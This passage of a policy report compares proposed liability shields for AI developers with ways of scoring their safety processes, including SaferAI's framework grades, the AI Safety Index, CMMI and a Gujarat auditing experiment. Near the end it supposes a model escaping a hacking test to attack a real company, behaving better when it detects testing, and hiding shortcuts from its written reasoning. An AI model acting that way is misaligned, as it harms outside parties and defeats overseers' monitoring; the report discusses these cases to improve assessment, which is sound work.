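Illinois's SB 3444 required less of developers than either Ball's proposal or the 2025 California bill. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026, PPC Land reports, and OpenAI backed it. Its main rule, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), is that a developer is not liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer must also publish safety and transparency reports. Neither condition involves an outside certifier, and the protection has no fixed term.

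The critical harms, according to Quartz (2026), include an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, property damage of $1 billion or more, and the malicious use of AI to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This reverses the threshold Ball suggested. Families could sue for ordinary negligence if a developer's carelessness contributed to ten deaths, but the shield would apply if it contributed to 100. A single catastrophe might bankrupt a developer, which is a possible argument for the shield but also a strong reason for the developer to prevent the catastrophe.

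The bill was in committee in April, and experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a competing bill that imposed duties instead of providing a shield.

The RISE Act, which US senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on its system and an error harms a client. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, tell professionals about known failures, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a failure. Recklessness or wilful misconduct would void the protection. The theory is that a doctor who knows a system's weaknesses can check its advice. This makes sense for a known weakness, but a doctor can't guard against one that the developer never looked for.

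Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as building AI to incite self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or with another recognised framework. The NIST framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing AI risks. NIST does not certify compliance with it, so once the attorney general had alleged a violation, the company would have to argue that it had complied. The defence does not stop an injured person from suing under other laws.

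### Letting one commitment count for another

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI argued that overlapping rules waste effort. California accepted only a small part of the proposal. Its frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, lets officials designate a federal rule that developers may follow instead of the state's rules on reporting safety incidents.

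The same two commitments reappeared in Illinois's SB 3444 as ways to qualify for the liability shield. The New American, a conservative magazine that opposed the bill, described one route based on codes of practice and another based on an agreement giving a federal agency access to a model for research and evaluation. It objected that liability would then depend less on outcomes than on whether a company had taken the right steps. That is a fair criticism of the federal route in particular, because a developer could qualify by agreeing to government testing before its model had passed any test.

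The EU gives signatories of its code less than OpenAI's request might suggest. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties until formal European standards are ready, but only following those standards creates a legal presumption that they do. The European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should reduce their paperwork. It also takes their commitments into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission could begin fining developers on 2 August 2026.

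The code's safety chapter covers both processes and models. Developers of the most capable models must maintain a safety framework and give the Commission a report on each model before release. Signing does not protect them from lawsuits by injured people. Most large American developers signed in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. This suggests that modest relief can be enough to persuade developers to sign when the underlying duties are compulsory anyway.

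### Faster review and lighter enforcement

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. In October, the legal publication Lawfare described one analyst's view that the result was a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer with good safety processes gets a faster or lighter review.

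The Institute for Security and Technology examined a federal blueprint that would make such testing compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, would test each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This relief would depend on how many staff CAISI had and not, as with the FDA's quicker reviews, on the developer's record.

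Another proposal would limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. A White House body has urged agencies to do this, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent. The idea is sensible because a company that fears punishment may hide an incident. But it rewards a report about one event, which reveals little about how the company normally works.

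The proposals differ most in who checks the developer:

| Proposal | Who judges | What they judge | How long relief lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Licensed private body | Company processes and models | While certified, with yearly audits | Certifier withdraws protection or loses its licence |
| SB 813, 2025 version | Private body designated by the attorney general | Models and applications | While certified; certifiers serve three-year terms | Certifier withdraws the certificate |
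| Illinois SB 3444 | A court, after the harm | Published reports and the developer's intent | No fixed term | Court finds intent or recklessness |
| RISE Act | A court, after the harm | Published documents about the model | While the documents are current | Late update, recklessness or misconduct |
| Texas law | Attorney general or court, after a violation | Internal review and risk management | No fixed term | Company cannot show compliance |
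| OpenAI's request | Whoever oversees the other commitment | Depends on that commitment | While the commitment lasts | Developer leaves or breaks it |
| EU code | European Commission | Processes and models | Until formal standards replace it | Commission finds that the developer has not followed it |

### Compulsory duties without a shield

Other proposals place requirements on developers without offering legal protection in return. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that state and international rules repeatedly include the same basic measures, such as a safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. In Illinois, SB 3261, the bill that Anthropic preferred, would require a published safety and child protection plan and an incident reporting system. It would also make a developer liable if its model caused a child's death,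 injury or severe emotional distress.

The most developed federal example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
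- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill measures both amounts over the previous three years.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

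If a developer's framework promises to test twice a year whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor checks that the developer ran the tests, and the verifier decides whether testing twice a year is enough. CMMI appraisers mostly do the auditor's kind of work, so the verifier fills a gap.

However, the verifier's standard is vague. The developer must have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. On a simple comparison of expected values, a model worth $10 billion would pass even with a 50% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Federal officials would have to write a stricter standard into the rules.

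A developer that breaks these requirements could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a single violation that lasted a year. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for 90 days at a time.

The bill text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) grants licensed verifiers immunity from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one missed danger could ruin them. But a merely careless verifier would risk little more than losing its licence or its client.

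Developers would still benefit from the bill because it would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That would displace much of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Every developer would get this relief regardless of its assessment results.

Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, and Trahan thanked Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, for its support (Capitol Releases). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more cautious in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The prior proposal was a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as bipartisan.

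### How far the comparison with CMMI goes

The FRONTIER Act's three tiers are based on a company's size and spending, not the maturity of its processes. A developer moves up by growing, whether or not its safety work improves. The mid-2026 version of SB 813 came closest to grading, with two standards, but the higher one covered qualities of an AI system in operation, such as reliability and security, rather than the maturity of a company's processes. Ball's certifiers could choose to award grades, but a developer only has to pass to qualify for his shield.

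CMMI's history with maturity levels therefore applies only loosely, since no AI developer would collect statistics on a trivial process to reach level 5. The problems with its appraisals apply much more directly, because Ball's certifiers and the verifiers in California and Washington would also have to decide what evidence to trust and which parts of a company to examine, usually for a client that chose them. A pass that determines whether victims can sue would also give companies a stronger reason to manipulate the result than most CMMI customers did.

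### Whether a shield brings firms in or lets them off

Supporters of relief point out that a voluntary scheme must offer participants something. The FDA's programmes fit this argument, since device makers that take part get fewer inspections, while drug makers get only advice and have little reason to volunteer. A shield could also make safety spending easier to justify, because a developer would know in advance which standard to meet and what it would get for doing so.

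Critics reply that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a financial reason to do safety work. The newsletter Material Tech argued that the 2025 version of SB 813 would remove companies' main incentive for safety and so put a heavy burden on the certifiers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, similarly arguing that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

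An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and prevents $30 million of harm from misuse. If victims can recover all their losses in court, the developer saves money by installing it. With a shield, the developer pays nothing for the harm, so it saves $20 million by leaving the safeguard out, unless its certifier requires the safeguard. Ball's exception for gross negligence might not apply, because failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents is often only ordinary negligence.

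But victims rarely recover everything. If they recover only half, the $20 million safeguard saves the developer only $15 million in claims, so it would not adopt the safeguard because of lawsuits alone either. A certifier that required the safeguard would protect the public better than the courts would. The value of the shield therefore depends on the certifier's standard, and a weak standard would leave the public worse off than no scheme at all.

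Strong standards are hard to write at present. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. There is also little agreement about the main risks. A certifier could approve a developer in good faith and still miss the danger that later caused harm, and under a liability shield the victims would bear the loss.

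The case for liability relief is weaker where legislators can make assessment compulsory. With only about five frontier labs, the government does not need to attract volunteers. The Institute for Security and Technology thought the government might even run the assessments itself, more quickly and independently than a new private industry could. The Institute also thought that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give force to a developer's other duties.

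### The incoming Congress

Federal proposals differ on developers' liability. The Fulcrum summarises a federal policy framework under which developers would not be liable for misuse by third parties. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its contents list, published by her office, includes a compulsory evaluation programme, liability for developers and limits on contracts that waive that liability. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, Manatt judged the draft unlikely to advance as written.

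By autumn, proposals had shifted towards stricter duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and ban conflicting state laws. On 7 October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). She had already co-sponsored compulsory verification, so she evidently sees lawsuits and assessments as complementary, whereas Ball would trade one for the other. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

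None of these ideas has come close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act and the RISE Act will both lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

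Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, lists mandatory independent testing of advanced systems among their plans. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so a compromise combining mandatory testing with some protection for developers remains possible.

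## How the safety processes of AI developers are scored

Giving developers legal relief in exchange for good safety processes requires a way to judge those processes. Nonprofits, standards bodies and the owner of CMMI have already built several such methods. Some grade a developer's written commitments, others examine what its staff do, and few test how its models behave.

### Scoring written promises

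The most detailed scheme comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying severe risks from its models and deciding what safeguards they need. The scorers read only these documents and left out research papers and reports on individual models, partly because large companies publish far more of both.

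They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and sorted them into four dimensions. Each dimension carries a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, what signs of danger trigger stronger safeguards, and how strong those safeguards must be.
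- Risk treatment covers security, protection against misuse, measures against loss of control, and monitoring after release.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what outsiders are told.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework scores 0 if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% if nothing could reasonably be added. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored governance and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, along with any supporting passages.

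Criterion 4.3.2, for example, covers whether the company involves external auditors. Ideally, independent experts with enough access would review the company's risks, controls and compliance with the framework. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of "whether we adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments". It also promised to ask outside experts for input. The scorers gave this 75%. The promise was firm and fairly detailed, but the review would cover only procedure, so nobody outside the company would judge whether the risk assessments were right. The policy also did not specify what access the reviewers would have.

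External audit makes up half of the audit score, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. It therefore accounts for 2.5% of the total (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25), and Anthropic's 75% on it adds about 1.9 points to its overall score of 34. OpenAI got 50% on it because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of its compliance. Companies get these points for promising a review, whether or not it takes place.

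| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
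| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The twelve companies' frameworks had a median score of 18%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the median for measures against loss of control was 6%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score means a framework falls short of what older industries do, which is unsurprising for a young field. But a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%.

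The scores are averages, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which CMMI's staged rule does not allow. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. If a scheme required that promise for level 2, all twelve would be at level 1.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance counted for 10% and the other dimensions for 30% each, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32.9% to 31.3%. G42's third place also needs some caution, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. SaferAI discloses this, and nothing suggests favouritism. But its staff also helped write the risk management model behind the criteria, so a company that followed SaferAI's advice would naturally score well.

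### What a better document proves

SaferAI publishes its criteria, reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company at the median could triple its score by copying its rivals' best provisions, without changing how anyone works. The Software Engineering Institute created the same problem when it published its questionnaire in 1987. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual model report, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

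A company can also do more than it promises. California can fine a developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". That cautious wording lowers the company's score. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that led in model capabilities. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because nobody is pressing them to follow through.

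Scoring written policies is a good way to detect when a company weakens its commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's policy had named the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, but a later version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained the changes. Both may have kept the same internal practices, but outsiders now have fewer specific commitments to hold them to.

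### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than the frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains, using 37 indicators, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't trace a grade back to a quotation, whereas they can with SaferAI's scores.

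Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), where the C+ boundary was 2.3, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade to a C. If a legal benefit had required a C+, OpenAI would have lost it over a difference smaller than the reviewers could plausibly measure.

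The index considers some evidence of what companies do, as well as their written policies. For example, the reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. A review of the policy alone would have missed this. The index also includes some results, such as models' scores on safety benchmarks. But it relies largely on public material, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

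The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and told Anthropic to restore its promise. Although this promise was one of Anthropic's most important, the company's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− between the two editions. The grade covers more than pausing, and the reviewers liked the framework's detail and its commitment to outside audits.

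eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. One product test from the same month allows a rough comparison. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two models held and two broke for under $300 each.

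| Developer | SaferAI framework score | Index grade | Model tested | Result of FAR.AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | Claude Fable 5 | Held |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | GPT-5.6 Sol | Held |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Broke for under $300 |
| xAI | 16% | F | Grok 4.5 | Broke for under $300 |

The two developers with the highest scores made the two models that held up in the test. This is mildly encouraging for process scores, but chance would produce the same match one time in six. The scores for safeguards against misuse, the part of SaferAI's evaluation closest to the test, match the results less well. Google DeepMind scored 40% on them, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. One possible reason is that Google DeepMind's framework describes safeguards it "may include" once a model reaches a critical level of capability, which gives little information about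 a model that has not reached that level.

### Certificates, maturity models and audits

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, check its own performance and correct faults. An outside certification body examines documents and records and interviews staff, so the audit covers some of what staff do as well as written policy. But the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own objectives. The standard requires a method for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it sets no limit on the risk of, for example, a biological attack.

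The NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Consultants and researchers have built maturity models from it that grade how thoroughly an organisation performs each function. If a company fills in the assessment questionnaire itself, its answers are unverified claims about its practices.

ISACA launched its own model, CMMI AI Maturity (AIM), in July for staff who handle governance, risk, compliance and security (Salivio, 2026, *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams*). ISACA created it because few organisations had translated their AI principles into daily operations, according to its *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration*. SaferAI's method cannot detect this gap between policy and practice, and an appraisal with interviews is a sensible way to look for it.

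However, AIM applies to using, buying, integrating and developing AI in every industry, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM Executive Summary* (2026). Appraisers use CMMI's existing methods, adapted for AI, and the institute has mapped the model's practices to ISO/IEC 42001. Safety is one of the model's many domains. ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New CMMI AI Maturity Model to Strengthen AI Governance* defines it as reducing the severity and likelihood of AI-related harm.

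The CMMI Institute offers a one-day course in planning and conducting AIM appraisals. That may be enough for an experienced appraiser to learn to check whether a bank controls its chatbots, but it would not prepare anyone to judge the quality of a frontier developer's test for biological weapons knowledge.

The most ambitious proposal comes from AVERI, a nonprofit launched in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole organisation, including its information security, internal use of unreleased models and safety decision-making.

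AVERI's paper describes four AI Assurance Levels and recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI. Unlike CMMI's maturity levels, which grade the company, these levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, so a developer could go through a level 4 audit and come out badly. This separation is useful because a CMMI rating gives a buyer one number and no indication of how thoroughly the appraisers looked. The proposal is still mostly a plan. It depends on a supply of qualified auditors that does not yet exist, on methods that the higher levels still lack, and on keeping the audits from becoming a checkbox exercise.

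| Instrument | Written policy | Observed practice | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's evaluation | All 65 criteria | None | None |
| AI Safety Index | Frameworks and other published policies | What companies disclose or others report | Some benchmark scores and known harms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments and objectives | Records and interviews within the chosen scope | Progress towards the company's own objectives |
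| NIST-based maturity models | Usually | Often self-reported | Depends on the model |
| CMMI AIM | Documents for the appraised practices | Appraisal by certified appraisers | Performance measures |
| AVERI's proposed audits | Safety and security claims | Non-public evidence from the whole organisation | Auditors' evaluation of systems |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | None | None | Cost of defeating a model's safeguards |

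### Few models, fast change and rare disasters

CMMI's higher levels assume that an organisation repeats similar projects and can compare them. A developer that released four major models a year would have only 12 to compare over the three years that a CMMI rating lasts, and it would probably have built each one differently. This makes frontier models even less like factory parts than software projects are.

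Developers repeat some of their safety work. They update their models often, run the same safety tests on each version, respond to reports of misuse and repair weaknesses in safeguards. They could track how long a repair takes, or how often a known attack succeeds, much as a company at CMMI level 4 tracks defects. CMMI's ideas suit these routines reasonably well, but they are poorly suited to the decision to release a much more capable model, because developers make that decision a few times a year and the stakes differ each time.

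CMMI also depends on a process staying stable long enough to be measured. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows tenfold between yearly audits and about a thousandfold over three years. The trend may not last, but safeguards that were adequate for the models an appraiser examined could become inadequate well before the rating expires.

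The hardest assumption to meet is that someone can count defects. Programmers can usually say whether software departs from its specification, but nobody has written a full specification of how a general-purpose model should behave. The harms that matter most are also too rare to calibrate a score against. Suppose developers with high scores have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those with low scores a 3% chance. A low-scoring developer would still have a 74% chance of avoiding one for ten years, compared with 90% for a high-scoring developer.

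A study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 765 years of experience from each group. Five developers would take roughly 300 years to accumulate the total for both groups. Researchers who tested CMM had data on thousands of defects and still could not determine how much difference a level made.

Small failures are more common than catastrophic ones, so they could be used to check a score. But the number found depends on how hard people look. A developer that doubles its testing staff will probably find more failures, just as a careful peer review finds more defects than a hurried one. It is also unknown whether a developer with few small failures is less likely to have a catastrophic one.

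### Failures that a good score could miss

Stelling and colleagues point out that their criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for defining the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, even if it set the thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

In the first case, an outside body tests a developer's model for hacking skills, and the model goes beyond the exercise and attacks a real company. The developer could have kept every promise in its framework and still trained a model that does this. The testers might share the blame for leaving the model a way out of the exercise, but an appraisal of the developer would not examine how they set up the test.

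Asking the model whether such an attack would be wrong might not help, because it could give the right answer and attack anyway. CMMI appraisers had a similar problem with staff who had rehearsed their interviews, because correct answers did not show how the staff worked.

Running the test again would show more than any policy document could. But product evidence can mislead, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in real use.

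In the second case, the mistake is inside the developer's own process. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training for taking shortcuts, and accidentally applies the penalty to the written reasoning too. Over 100 tasks, the shortcuts the model mentions in its reasoning fall from 50 to 20, but those it doesn't mention rise from 10 to 35. The total falls only from 60 to 55, and most of the remaining shortcuts are hidden from the developer.

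Anyone who tracked only the openly discussed shortcuts would see a large improvement. The developer might even have a written policy against penalising a model's reasoning. A scorer who read that policy could give the developer full marks without learning that a training run had departed from it.

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company states the assumptions behind its measures against loss of control, such as the assumption that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers. Google DeepMind scored highest of the twelve companies on this criterion, with 50%, for recognising that such assumptions matter. But no written statement could show that the assumption still held after a particular training run. To show that, someone would have to compare the settings that engineers intended with those they used, which is ordinary configuration management, and then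 check the model's behaviour against its reasoning.

Defenders of process evidence can fairly reply that good processes reveal such failures. In the first case, someone has to arrange a demanding test, investigate the attack and publish the result. In the second, someone has to doubt an encouraging figure and count the hidden shortcuts. A developer with weaker monitoring might keep using the faulty penalty because the figure fell from 50 to 20.

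That reply is right about what good processes are for, and it suggests better evidence than the wording of a policy. Assessors could examine which failures a developer found, how it found them and how long that took. But they cannot tell from the disclosed failures how many others the developer missed or withheld. If a score simply counted known failures, a developer could improve its score by not disclosing them, and improve it further by not looking for them at all.

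## How the rules of a relief scheme could answer the known failures

Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI developers have sound safety processes, and that an appraisal passes 90% of the sound developers and 20% of the unsound ones. These numbers are invented to show how a reward can change what a pass means. The appraisers pass 27 sound developers (90% of 30) and 14 unsound ones (20% of 70), so a developer that passes has a 66% chance of being sound (27 in 41).

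Now a legislature attaches a valuable benefit to passing. Unsound developers hire consultants, write the missing documents and rehearse their interviews until appraisers pass 60% of them. As a result, 42 unsound developers pass alongside the same 27 sound ones, and the chance that a passing developer is sound falls to 27 in 69, or 39%. Sound developers are now only 1.5 times as likely to pass as unsound ones (90 ÷ 60), down from 4.5 times (90 ÷ 20).

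A larger reward can make the rating less informative. Sound developers were already passing nearly every time, so almost all the extra passes go to unsound ones. The reward may also persuade some unsound developers to improve, as intended. But if 60% of the remaining unsound developers passed, the share of sound developers would have to rise from 30% to about 56% for a pass to be as strong evidence of soundness as it was at the start. A relief scheme therefore needs rules that make it hard to pass without improving.

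### Auditors that the client cannot choose

Under CMMI, the appraised company chooses and pays its appraiser. The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hire themselves. The auditor visits three times a year to measure pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater.

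The system had safeguards much like those in AI proposals. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Factories still paid an average of only about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

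Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
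- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

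The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of those factories too, to compare both groups of audits with independent readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

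The new rules cut these false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them. 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. The improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new ones.

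About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others, although the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

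A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

The experiment tested the new rules only as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

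Parts of this design would suit AI well, because a second team can rerun a safety test on the same version of a model, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But no instrument measures whether a developer's safety staff have enough authority to stop a release. Assessors in the ISO/IEC 15504 trials often disagreed even after hearing the same interviews, and paying them to agree could lead them to guess each other's answers. Any pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on tests that another team can repeat.

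If such rules cut false passes in the opening example by the same 80%, from 60% to 12%, a pass would mean a 76% chance of soundness despite the large reward. That reduction may be optimistic for something harder to assess than smoke. Random assignment also means that each new appraiser has to learn how the company works. Where this takes long, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

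### Performance Track and the firms that volunteer

Gujarat's factories had to submit audits by law, whereas firms choose whether to join most relief schemes. From 2000 to 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary scheme called Performance Track for plants it considered environmental leaders. Members became a low priority for routine inspections, filed some air pollution reports less often, and could store hazardous waste for two or three times the usual period.

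To join Performance Track, a plant needed a good compliance record, a system for managing its environmental effects, contact with its local community, and a promise to improve beyond what the law required. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found that the EPA accepted 75% of applications, based on a 29-page form and a check of its enforcement records, without first visiting the plants. When officials visited 24 members in 2003, they found substandard management systems at 15. The agency then required an independent audit of each applicant's system, and these problems became less common.

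Evidence on whether members performed better than other plants is mixed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) used a random sample of 40 members. Most had better records on compliance and toxic releases than their industry's average, but some had worse. The inspectors could assess the commitments of 30 members, and only 2 of those had met all of them. The EPA replied that the plants had met more than half of their individual commitments and that many of these were deliberately ambitious.

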